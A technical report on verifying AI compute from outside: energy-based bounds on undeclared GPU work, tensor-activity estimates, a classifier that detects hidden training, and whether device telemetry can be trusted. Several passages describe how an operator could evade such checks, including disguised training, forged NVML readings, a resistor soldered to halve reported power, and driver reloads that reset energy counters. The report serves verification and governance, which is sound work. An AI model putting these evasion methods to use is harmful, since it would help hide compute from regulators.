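Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran. An honest operator's reading can then be as high as the declared operations times r_hi, plus the highest overhead, and the verifier has grounds for suspicion only above that level. But if the declared work used only r_lo per operation, other work could have used energy equal to the declared operations times (r_hi − r_lo) without pushing the reading above that level. The energy total doesn't show whether that energy went into the declared work or something else. Because the overhead is also uncertain, undeclared work could use a further ΔE₀ undetected.

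Dividing this energy by r_cov converts it into operations, and dividing by the machine's capacity C_max converts the operations into a fraction. The result is the energy limit:

energy limit = h · (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔE₀ / (r_cov · C_max)

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. The rest of the period could hold more operations than the declared format would allow if the undeclared work used a faster format, so the remaining time has to be multiplied by γ:

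capacity limit = γ · (1 − h)

Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

Here is an example with invented values. A machine could perform 100 trillion operations in its declared format during the period, and the operator declares 50 trillion, so h = 0.5. A declared operation costs between 0.6 and 1.0 pJ, an undeclared one costs at least 0.3 pJ, the verifier knows the overhead exactly, and γ = 2. An honest run uses between 30 and 50 joules, not counting overhead. If the meter shows 50 joules, the declared work may account for all of them. It may also account for only 30, and the other 20 joules would be enough for about 67 trillion operations at 0.3 pJ. The energy limit is therefore

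0.5 × (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.3 ≈ 0.67

and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The smaller value is 0.67, so the reading can't exclude undeclared work equal to two-thirds of the machine's capacity.

More declared work raises the energy limit, because every declared operation adds to the uncertainty. It also lowers the capacity limit, because it leaves less time for undeclared work. β is highest where the two limits meet, which in the example is at h = 0.6, where both are 0.8. A machine that spends the whole period on declared work at its peak rate has a β of zero, however uncertain the energy per operation is.

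Measuring for longer doesn't lower β, because the calculation already assumes a perfect meter. The remaining uncertainty comes from the energy used per operation, which is just as uncertain after a month as after a day. Fluctuations in the power reading also give no further information about the total computation, as long as r and P₀ may vary freely within their ranges. They can help show what kind of work ran, which Kimpson and colleagues investigated separately.

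### The A100 measurements

The worst-case figure for the A100 rests on these inputs, for a declared workload in fp16:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared fp16 operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 2,048 × 2,048 matrix multiplications with different values and data locations |
| Lowest energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 pJ in int8, 0.76 pJ in fp16 | Rise in energy as the researchers added operations to a fixed job |
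| Range of overhead power | 41.2 W | Readings from an idle card in five different states |
| γ | 2 for int8, 1 for fp16 | NVIDIA's published peak rates |

For the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 variants: five number formats, two data locations, and six sets of values that ranged from all zeros to a pattern in which neighbouring numbers differ in every bit. Each run lasted about 1.5 seconds. The size of the matrices determines the exact number of operations, so they could calculate the energy per operation without a utilisation counter. Across all formats, it varied 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, but within fp16 it varied only twofold. The figure of 1.16 uses the twofold range and so assumes that the verifier can confirm the declared format.

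Dividing a run's total energy by its number of operations overstates the energy an undeclared operation adds, because the total includes idle power that the chip would have drawn anyway. The researchers therefore fixed a ten-second period and an fp16 job that filled 30% of it, added different known amounts of work, and measured how the total energy rose. The rise was almost perfectly linear, at 0.53 pJ per int8 operation and 0.77 pJ per fp16 operation. The values in the table are the lower ends of the statistical confidence ranges. The added operations multiplied zeros, which uses the least energy but does no useful work.

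The overhead, which is the power an idle card draws, ranged from 62.9 watts before any program had started to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% meter error in both directions widens the range to 59.8–101.0 watts.

With these inputs β is highest at a declared utilisation of 0.42, where the energy limit is

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16

and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16. (The 312 is the A100's fp16 peak in trillions of operations per second, which cancels the trillionths in the picojoules.) β can exceed 1 because the chip's int8 rate is twice its fp16 rate.

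Declared utilisation makes a large difference. At h = 0.1, which is plausible for an inefficient chatbot service, the same formula gives about 0.47, and at h = 0.9 it gives 0.2. The worst case is common, because large training runs often reach an MFU of around 40%. A training program that runs at 40% may occupy the chip the whole time, waiting for data when it isn't calculating, but the capacity limit counts the other 60% as available for undeclared work. A verifier that also knew how long the declared job should take could narrow the bound, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest combining energy and time in future work.

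The bound of 1.16 also assumes that declared work, undeclared work and overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be physically impossible. To find out how much of the uncertainty is real, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair performed the same declared operations, and one also performed a known number of additional operations. They counted a pair as indistinguishable if the energy of the run with additional operations was within three standard deviations of the average for runs with only the declared operations. The largest difference in computation within an indistinguishable pair was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at a declared utilisation of 0.216. That pair met the criterion only narrowly, but it shows that the uncertainty isn't just a product of cautious assumptions.

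At that utilisation the formula gives 0.72. The gap arises partly because the measured runs did not reach the lowest and highest energy per operation at the same time, and partly because the programs ran well below the chip's peak rates. With the rates that the researchers' own programs achieved (247 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 308 trillion in int8), the worst case would be 0.91 instead of 1.16. They were right not to use 0.91 as the bound, since other code gets closer to the published peaks. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* measured up to 608 trillion int8 operations per second on an A100, 97% of the peak. For a verifier that knows the number format and the energy total, the true worst case on this GPU lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

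### What further information is worth

Kimpson and colleagues next calculate, in cumulative steps, how far β would fall if the verifier knew more.

**Clock speed and data location.** A verifier who knew the clock speed could work out the voltage, and therefore one of the four factors. The researchers give no β for this step because they could not vary the clock and no verifier can yet observe it reliably. Three methods might help, but none is ready for use: the chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could lock its clocks by policy, or an antenna next to the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions.

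**Energy used by the declared work (0.34).** Re-executing the declared work narrows the 1.10–2.19 pJ range to the difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. The researchers assume this difference is 0.05 pJ, which gives a β of 0.34. Three other A100s were within 2–3% of the first, and a difference of that size would give a β of 0.29–0.32. For hardware from different manufacturers, the researchers try 0.2 pJ, which gives about 0.54.

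All these values require the verifier to know the clock speed. Without it, the verifier can't rule out that the declared job ran at a different voltage from the re-execution, so β stays at about 1. Since nobody can supply the clock reading yet, re-execution currently does little to narrow a bound based on energy alone.

**The kind of undeclared work (0.071).** The floor of 0.51 pJ per operation comes from multiplying zeros. Useful work uses more energy. As an example, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text with its weights converted to int8. It used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation in two configurations. If the undeclared work uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation (the lower confidence limit), β falls to 0.071.

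This step assumes something about the undeclared work, which the verifier hasn't seen. The researchers don't claim that all useful computation uses at least this much energy, and their data suggest that some uses less. In their matrix multiplications, an int8 operation used only about 1.5 pJ even with the most energy-intensive values. Using 1.5 pJ instead of 2.53 in the formula gives a β of about 0.12.

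A card that works throughout the period must draw more overhead than one on which no program has started, so readings from the second kind can be left out. This reduces the width of the overhead range from 41.2 watts to 31.3 watts and lowers β to 0.059. The overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. If a trusted sensor at the site measured the overhead directly, only the meter error of about 8.5 watts would remain, and β would be 0.030.

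The researchers also consider the case where the verifier can assume that undeclared work runs in fp16. They think this is reasonable for someone secretly training a frontier model, because they do not consider int8 training a viable way to reach the capabilities such a developer would want. The assumption raises the floor from 0.51 to 0.76 pJ and lowers γ from 2 to 1. β then falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier has re-executed the declared work at a known clock speed. The researchers do not apply this assumption to the Pythia measurements, which used int8 for most of the arithmetic.

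### The same values for 10,000 A100s

The cluster of 10,000 A100s described at the beginning can perform at most about 8.1 × 10²⁴ fp16 operations in thirty days. Multiplying this capacity by β gives the amount of undeclared computation that the energy records could not exclude. The last column shows how long undeclared computation at that rate would take to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

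| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Operations not excluded in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy total, declared work and its format | 1.16 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 32 days |
| The same, with undeclared work in fp16 | 0.66 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 weeks |
| The same as the first row, but only what the paired runs demonstrated | 0.41 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| Clock speed, data location and re-executed energy cost | 0.34 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 months |
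| Also: undeclared work costs at least as much as the Pythia layer | 0.071 | 5.7 × 10²³ | 17 months |
| Also: overhead of a card in use | 0.059 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 21 months |
| Also: overhead reported directly | 0.030 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.4 years |

With only the energy total, the declared work and its format, the verifier could not rule out undeclared computation amounting to more than three times PaLM's training in a single month. At 0.41, the figure the paired runs demonstrated, the monthly amount that could go undetected would still exceed PaLM's training, while at 0.059 it would be less than a fifth of it. At that lower rate, undeclared computation would take more than a year to reach the threshold of a rule against training runs of 10²⁵ operations, but less than a week if the threshold were 10²³.

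These figures are upper limits on the undeclared computation that could have taken place, and they don't measure how likely it is. Reaching 10²⁵ operations this way would require using every operation that the energy reading can't exclude on the same model. In the first row, those operations would also be in int8, which counts towards the threshold but is less useful for training.

The overhead is uncertain over a range of 41.2 watts per card, which adds up to 412 kilowatts for the cluster. Over thirty days that is about 300 megawatt-hours, enough for 2 × 10²⁴ operations at 0.51 pJ each.

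### How far the assumptions hold

The bound assumes an error-free meter whose readings nobody can falsify. The A100 measurements instead used the GPU's own energy counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory where nobody is cheating. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so the researchers used the 5% figure that the company gives for power readings on much older GPUs. A real verifier would read a meter on the supply line, which also measures conversion losses and cooling, so the overhead would be less certain.

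The effect of a wider overhead range depends on what else the verifier knows. Doubling the range raises the worst case only from 1.16 to about 1.28, but raises the 0.059 value proportionally more, to about 0.10. The low values therefore depend most on a good meter and a well-understood overhead, and the researchers have not yet tested them with an external meter.

The assumption that the declared work ran matters more. In the invented example, the declared work accounted for at least 30 of the 50 joules. If it had never run, all 50 joules would be unexplained, enough for 167 trillion operations at 0.3 pJ each. The whole period would also be free for undeclared work, so the capacity limit would be 2. The uncertainty would grow from 0.67 to 1.67 times the machine's capacity. A power meter can't confirm that the declared work ran, so every value of β depends on how well re-execution or some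 other check has tested the declaration. Padded code would weaken the bound in the same way, because the declaration would include operations that the chip never performed.

All the measurements come from seven A100s on one computing cluster, running one driver version. The cards agreed closely, which suggests that the results hold for other A100s, but the results don't carry over to other GPU models. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* reports that the H800 performed on average 1.6 times as many operations per watt as the A100 with one type of matrix instruction, but that its advantage was only 5% with a newer type.

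In the same tests, an A100 repeating a single int8 instruction performed 3.41 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.29 pJ per operation including idle power, well below the floor of 0.51 pJ. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because repeating one instruction avoids most of the data movement in a complete matrix multiplication and does no useful work. But if the bound is meant to cover everything the hardware could do, it should arguably use the lower figure, which would raise the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.46.

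Newer chips also offer faster formats. For NVIDIA's B200, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second in fp16, while *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit format. If a verifier had to allow for undeclared work in 4 bits, γ would be about 3.4 instead of 2, and the capacity limit would rise accordingly. A 4-bit operation is less useful for training than a 16-bit one, so a larger β on such a chip would not necessarily let more training go unnoticed. A verifier would have to decide which formats matter for the rule it is enforcing, then measure the energy ranges again for each chip model.

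The step from one GPU to 10,000 is the least certain part of the conversion. Multiplying by the number of chips assumes each is a separate machine with its own energy reading and the same declared utilisation. In a data centre, chips share power supplies and cooling, a single meter may cover many of them, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate the bound for that case.

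## What utilisation counters record and how well they identify a job

The chip's own counters can supply some of the information that an energy total leaves out. They record whether a program was running, how fast the clock ran and, on data-centre GPUs, how often the tensor cores were busy. A verifier could use them to estimate the number of operations or identify the kind of job, but only if the readings are authentic.

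### What each counter measures

NVML provides basic counters on nearly every NVIDIA GPU. For data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA also supplies more detailed "profiling fields" through its Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a program for monitoring clusters. These fields refer to parts of the chip, such as the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which run programs, and the tensor cores inside them. An H100 has 132 SMs, each with four tensor cores.

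| Counter | Source | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | NVML | Share of the sampling period in which at least one kernel (a program on the GPU) was running |
| Memory utilisation | NVML | Share of the sampling period in which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | NVML | Amount of memory that programs have reserved |
| SM clock, memory clock | NVML | Current clock speeds |
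| Power draw | NVML | Watts for the whole board, averaged over a short window |
| SM activity | DCGM | Share of time in which an SM had work assigned to it, averaged over all SMs |
| Tensor activity | DCGM | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy, averaged over all SMs |

GPU utilisation measures the share of time that a program is running on the GPU, not how much computing the GPU does. A program that runs continuously on one of the H100's 132 SMs brings the reading to 100%, even though the other 131 are idle. Memory utilisation has the same weakness, because a slow, steady flow of data can count as use for the whole period.

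SM activity is a better guide than GPU utilisation to how much arithmetic a chip is doing, since it drops when SMs have no work, but it still counts an SM as active while its work is waiting for data. When a chatbot generates text for a few users, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights, so GPU utilisation and SM activity can both be high while the tensor cores do very little. Of these counters, only tensor activity tracks the arithmetic itself.

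### Estimating operations from tensor activity

Tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI work, so a verifier could estimate the number of operations as

operations ≈ A · R · (f / f₀) · t

A is the average tensor activity, R is the chip's peak rate in the number format it used, and t is the time in seconds. The clock correction compares the actual clock speed, f, with f₀, the clock speed NVIDIA uses to calculate the peak rate.

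Suppose an H100 reports 100% GPU utilisation and 30% tensor activity for an hour, while working in a 16-bit format at clock speed f₀. Its peak rate is 989 trillion operations per second, so it performed about

0.30 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A verifier who mistook GPU utilisation for the share of peak capacity would get 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. For the 4,000 H100s in the earlier example, running for 20 days, the verifier would estimate 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10²⁴. The difference is nearly half the European threshold for systemic risk.

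The better estimate still has several sources of error:

- **Clock speed.** A chip that runs a quarter slower than f₀ performs a quarter fewer operations at the same tensor activity, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ in the example. NVML reports the clock, so the verifier can correct for this, but the clock may change between readings.
- **Number format.** If the work was in 8 bits, which roughly doubles the H100's peak rate, 30% activity means 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.
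- **Sparsity.** When two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, recent NVIDIA GPUs can skip them. NVIDIA's data sheets often count the skipped operations, which doubles the stated peak. A verifier who uses that peak for ordinary work will overestimate the work by a factor of two.
- **Sampling.** Each reading is an average over an interval. Some GPUs can't record all profiling fields simultaneously, so DCGM alternates between them and each average covers only part of the interval. This matters less for long, regular jobs.

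The estimate counts hardware operations, so it includes any recomputation. At full clock speed and without recomputation, the 4,000-GPU training job, which has an MFU of 40%, should show tensor activity of about 40%. If the reading is 53%, the program may have recomputed the entire forward pass, the clock may have run a quarter slower than f₀, or the chips may have done a third more work than the operator declared. A verifier can test the second explanation with the clock readings, but needs re-execution to distinguish the other two.

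This counter doesn't record arithmetic done outside the tensor cores. The omission is small on an A100, whose general-purpose cores peak at about 6% of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate. A verifier could measure the formula's total error by running matrix multiplications of known size, like those Kimpson and colleagues ran on the A100.

### How accurate the reported power is

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about the accuracy of power readings. The ±5% that Kimpson and colleagues assumed for the A100 comes from the NVML reference, which gives it only for Fermi and Kepler, two GPU generations from the early 2010s. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) applies the ±5% to NVML power readings in general. The help text of nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that displays NVML readings, gave the accuracy as ±5 watts when Yang, Adámek and Armour tested the tool for *Part-time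 Power Measurements* (2023).

Yang and colleagues examined more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations, up to the H100 and GH200. For about 20 cards they could physically access, they compared the readings with those of a meter between the power supply and the GPU. The error was roughly proportional to the power and within 5% for most cards. At the 700 watts an H100 can draw, a 5% error is 35 watts, seven times the margin given in the help text.

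The proportional error comes from the sensor, in which a chip measures the voltage across a small resistor that carries the current. If the resistor is 3% off its nominal value, every reading will be about 3% off. Measuring for longer doesn't reduce the error, but calibration does, because the error hardly changes on any one card. Yang and colleagues found that correcting for a card's own error brought the remaining difference close to zero. A verifier could therefore calibrate each card once against a trusted meter. Across thousands of uncalibrated cards, the errors may partly cancel, though Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

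Timing causes larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the "instant" power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only the last 25, so the sensor misses three-quarters of the chip's activity. When an A100 ran the same short program four times in a row, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's default reading averages power over one second, which makes it smoother but causes it to lag behind the actual draw. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and an ordinary processor, the GPU's "instant" reading also includes the processor's power.

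For nine ordinary programs, including three AI models, running each once and adding up the reported power gave an average error of 39% in the energy estimate. Yang and colleagues reduced this to 5% by running each program many times, varying the start times and discarding the earliest readings. An operator won't repeat a month of work for a verifier, but a long training run already consists of many thousands of similar steps, so its sampling error should be much smaller than that of a program that lasts a third of a second.

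These tests concern power readings. For their bound, Kimpson and colleagues used NVML's cumulative energy counter, which Yang and colleagues did not examine. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) also uses the energy counter, because one-second averages can't resolve short periods of decoding. On an A100, Yang and colleagues' corrected energy figure was still 5.4% too low, so Kimpson and colleagues' 5% margin is reasonable but not generous.

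A second comparison with an external sensor used a newer but smaller card, the RTX 4000 Ada. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVML's instantaneous readings agreed reasonably well with the external sensor overall but missed the short dips in power between phases of a program. The drop during an optimiser update is also a short dip, so a verifier may not find it in NVML readings. In the same tests, the built-in sensor of an AMD card, the W7700, agreed closely with the external sensor, so not all GPUs have this problem.

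Despite these problems, researchers often treat NVML power readings as the true value. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) does so for its power model and notes that external meters need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters.

### Recognising training from nine counters

Estimating operations would help a verifier enforce a compute threshold. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Rahman (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Tajdari (University of Virginia) asked instead if the basic NVML counters can show whether a GPU is training a model.

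The nine counters recorded once a second were GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, the two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Tensor activity was not recorded. The nine GPU models ranged from a laptop RTX 4050 to NVIDIA's B200 for data centres, with up to eight GPUs in one machine.

The collection contains 1,404 runs. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 in which the researchers tried to disguise it. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, and the largest they used for inference had 671 billion. The runs lasted about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average.

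Rahman and Tajdari divided each recording into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 figures per window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure whether power, utilisation or memory use follows a repeating pattern. A random forest, made up of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified each window as training or not.

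A snapshot of the hardware's activity isn't enough to identify a job, so the changes over time are necessary. A separate test on an H100 measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte the chip moves to or from memory. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt, for instance, has an arithmetic intensity very similar to that of training.

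The classifier was right for 98.2% of windows. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. The paper presents the 98.2% as a result for undisguised work, but the test included 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so at least 413 of them must have been disguised.

To get this figure, the researchers split the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, but other runs of the same program could appear in the training data. The 98.2% therefore mostly measures how well the classifier recognises programs it was trained on. When the researchers left all runs of an undisguised program out of the training data, the average accuracy was 97.6%.

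The classifier also worked well on GPU models it had not been trained on. The researchers trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, holding out each model in turn. It made no errors on eight of the nine and was more than 99% accurate on the other, the B200. However, it had probably seen most of the programs during training, running on other GPUs. A classifier trained on just one consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre GPUs, so a verifier would need recordings from a wide range of hardware.

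False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where about half the windows came from training. If only 1% of a cluster's windows came from training, the same error rates would make about three out of four flagged windows false alarms. A GPU running only inference would produce around 2,600 false alarms a month, at one window every 30 seconds. A verifier would therefore have to look at the share of windows flagged over hours or days. This works if false alarms occur at random, but not if the classifier consistently mistakes one legitimate program for training. The verifier can also raise the threshold for a flag, but would then miss more training.

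The operator of the chatbot cluster described at the beginning of the report says it is running inference for many users at once. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test this kind of inference, and they never monitored a job that ran across several machines. So nobody knows yet how often the classifier would flag an honest chatbot service on 10,000 chips.

### Detection rates when the operator disguises training

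In the more demanding part of the study, the researchers went through five rounds of designing new disguises for training and then retraining the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguise, each with one or more variants.

The classifier detected 100% of disguises from families in its training data. That figure is of limited use to a verifier, because a real operator could invent a disguise that nobody has recorded. The researchers simulated this with leave-one-out testing. For each family, they trained the classifier on ordinary work and the other families of disguises, then tested it on the family they had left out.

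| Round | Families | Detected after training on undisguised work only | Detected with that family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 2 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, single GPU | 3 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, with access to the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

Training on other disguises helped. The average detection rate over all 20 families was 92.2% in the leave-one-out tests, and only five families fell below 90%. The lowest rate was 42.6%, for a family in round 5, where the researchers assumed that the operator had a copy of the previous classifier and could study it. Before retraining, the round 5 disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time.

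A detection rate of 43% could still be useful, because the classifier flags only about 3% of windows that contain no training. If it flagged 43% of the windows in a long run, the run would stand out. But the 43% is an average over three variants, and the classifier might catch one variant nearly always and another almost never. A verifier would need the results for each variant to know whether it does.

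The leave-one-out figures are probably somewhat optimistic about new disguises. The same two researchers invented all the disguise families, so the one they left out may resemble the ones they kept. They also added statistics to the classifier in response to the disguises in rounds 3 and 5, and kept those statistics even when they left those disguises out of the training data. A test with disguises from an independent team would be more convincing.

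Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has a structural advantage, especially when training uses several GPUs. They attribute the high detection rates for multi-GPU training partly to traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. However, none of the nine counters measures this traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up its indirect effects. The result also comes from four families on machines with at most eight GPUs, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

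The main theoretical argument is that training on a given number of tokens uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same tokens, because training includes a backward pass. An operator can spread this energy over time but can't avoid using it. The argument is sound for a fixed number of tokens, but the counters don't record tokens. A GPU that trains on one million tokens may use about as much energy as one that processes three million for inference. To tell these jobs apart by their energy use, the verifier would need a trustworthy token count from the job declaration.

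The researchers also argue that disguises waste too much computing time to be economic for frontier training. This is plausible, but they leave it to future work to measure how much time the round 5 disguises waste. An operator with plenty of spare chips and no deadline might accept a slow hidden run.

The study includes a small check of the power readings. For 49 programs on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, the researchers compared NVML with a smart plug at the wall. Across the undisguised programs, the relationship was

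wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 watts

They take the slope of 0.97 as confirmation that NVML accurately tracks changes in GPU power, but it shows only that NVML and the smart plug roughly agreed. The comparison can't confirm an accuracy of a few per cent, because losses in the computer's power supply should make the slope greater than 1 and individual readings typically differed from the line by 38 watts. The more useful finding for a verifier is that in some disguised runs the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The smart plug registered the additional power, but NVML did not.

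### What the counters reveal about the model

The counters contain no weights, training data or user text, which is why Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving, but a series of readings can still reveal a good deal about the model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack called Energon, which identified a language model's family and design settings using only NVML's power and temperature readings, without administrator rights. Another attack, Veiled Pathways, used NVML's data-traffic readings to identify which language model a different customer was running on the same GPU.

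After Energon, NVIDIA recommended turning off telemetry for GPUs that several customers share and for confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a customer's work from the owner of the machine. An operator that follows this advice has a legitimate reason not to supply the counters that the classifier needs. But if the readings can identify a model, a verifier might use them to check whether the operator ran the model it declared.

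Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, pursue this second possibility with far more detailed counters. Their system uses Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that programmers normally use to find out why a kernel is slow. It records each kernel's activity separately, including figures related to its operations and the number of bytes it loads from memory. These measurements depend on the size of the matrices and therefore on the size of the model.

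The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains two kinds of test. The first checks a cloud provider's claim to be running a model of at least a certain size, for a customer who wants to be sure the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper one. The software searches for a model below that size that would also fit the counter readings, and rejects the claim if it finds one. The tests use claimed minimums of 0.75 and 1.25 times the model's true size, so the software should accept the first claim and reject the second. The recordings come from GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models running on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100, and each covers only two generated tokens.

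The second test checks a claimed maximum size, which is closer to what a regulator would want to enforce. Its data covers 14 cases based on one small layer configuration, and in 13 of them the operator tries to hide the true size. These cases cover a much narrower range of conditions than Rahman and Tajdari's study, and they involve only inference.

Collecting this detail makes jobs much slower. Rahman and Tajdari report that reading Wave's counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. They also report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy using 24 counters. Their account needs some caution, because they cite the Wave paper under a different title and describe its task as separating types of inference, whereas sept-usc describes checks on model size.

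Even at the lower end of that range, no operator could leave such a tool running on a working cluster. It would suit re-execution better, where the verifier repeats only a small sample of the declared work and can tolerate the delay. The tool could then measure how many operations each kernel performs and how much data it moves, which would also help explain the power reading from the original run.

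## Whether a device's own readings can be trusted

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and the formula for estimating operations from tensor activity both rely on the readings being the ones the chip produced. Researchers who ran the machines themselves could safely assume this. But a verifier would receive the readings from the operator's computer, after several pieces of software had handled them.

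### From the chip to the verifier

Suppose the verifier wants to know how busy one GPU's tensor cores were over the past minute. The figure passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Circuits count the clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy | NVIDIA designed it, but the operator has the board |
| Firmware | The GPU's built-in software turns the count into a reading | NVIDIA writes and signs it |
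| Driver | Software in the server's operating system fetches the reading | NVIDIA supplies it, but the operator installs it and could alter it |
| NVML or DCGM | Software libraries hand the reading to other programs | The same |
| Monitoring agent | A program collects, stores and sends readings | Operator |
| Verifier's computer | The verifier records what arrives | Verifier |

Falsifying readings from the driver onwards takes only administrator rights and some programming. The operator could replace the NVML library with a version that reports 15% tensor activity when the true figure is 45%, and every program that queried the library would get the false figure. The operator could instead edit the agent's stored readings.

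Firmware is harder to alter, because the GPU should refuse to load any that NVIDIA hasn't signed. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server with administrator rights can still reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Signed firmware doesn't protect the power sensor either, because an operator can roughly halve the reported power by soldering an identical resistor in parallel with the sensor's own.

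Signing the readings on the server solves none of these problems. The server signs whatever figure its software holds, with a key the operator can use freely, so a forged reading of 15% has as valid a signature as a true one.

### What a hardware-rooted reading would need

The GPU itself would have to sign the reading before any of the operator's software handled it. In a simple design, it would send the values M, n, i and c along with

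signature = Sign(k; M, n, i, c)

where k is a secret key, M identifies the firmware, n is a random number from the verifier, i is a sequence number and c is the counter value. Each part prevents a different kind of fraud:

- The device key k never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. An operator that could copy k could sign invented readings on any computer.
- M comes from measured boot. As the chip starts, each piece of firmware hashes the next one before running it. The verifier compares the hashes with published values, which rules out a genuine chip running firmware that misreports its own counters.
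- A protected read path carries c from the circuit to the signing unit, and the server cannot write to the counter, reset it or pause it. Without this protection, a genuine chip with genuine firmware could sign a false figure.
- The random number n, called a nonce, is different for every request. The operator can't predict it, so it can't answer with a reading it saved last week.
- The sequence number i rises by one with every reading and never goes back, so the verifier notices if the operator withholds one.

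A gap in the sequence shows that a reading is missing, but not what it contained. The counter should therefore be a running total that survives restarts, so that the next reading also covers the gap. NVIDIA's energy counter doesn't survive a driver reload. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists the data that the company's monitoring agent collects, describes the counter as the total since the driver was last reloaded. An operator could stop the agent, train a model overnight and reload the driver before starting the agent again. The verifier would see that the counter had restarted, which also happens during ordinary maintenance, but couldn't tell from it how much energy the training had used. An H100 drawing 700 watts for ten hours would use about 25 megajoules.

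### What NVIDIA's GPUs can attest

Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs already have a device key and can attest to their firmware. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software on the server asks the GPU for evidence. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* includes an option to supply a nonce, and the software fetches the evidence through NVML by default.
2. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration. The certificate for its key leads back to NVIDIA.
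3. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares the evidence with reference values that NVIDIA generated when it built the firmware.
4. The service returns the result in a signed token, as NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service explains.

Any change to the evidence would invalidate its signature, even though it passes through a library the operator could have altered. Power and utilisation readings take much the same route without this protection. The "measurements" in the evidence describe the state of the firmware and configuration, not watts or tensor activity. A pass therefore means that the GPU is genuine and runs known firmware, but doesn't show how busy it was.

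The result also depends on NVIDIA's honesty. Intel offers a service that can check the evidence on a verifier's own premises, but notes that the service still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An American regulator might accept that, but under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on an American company to confirm whether the chips in American data centres were genuine.

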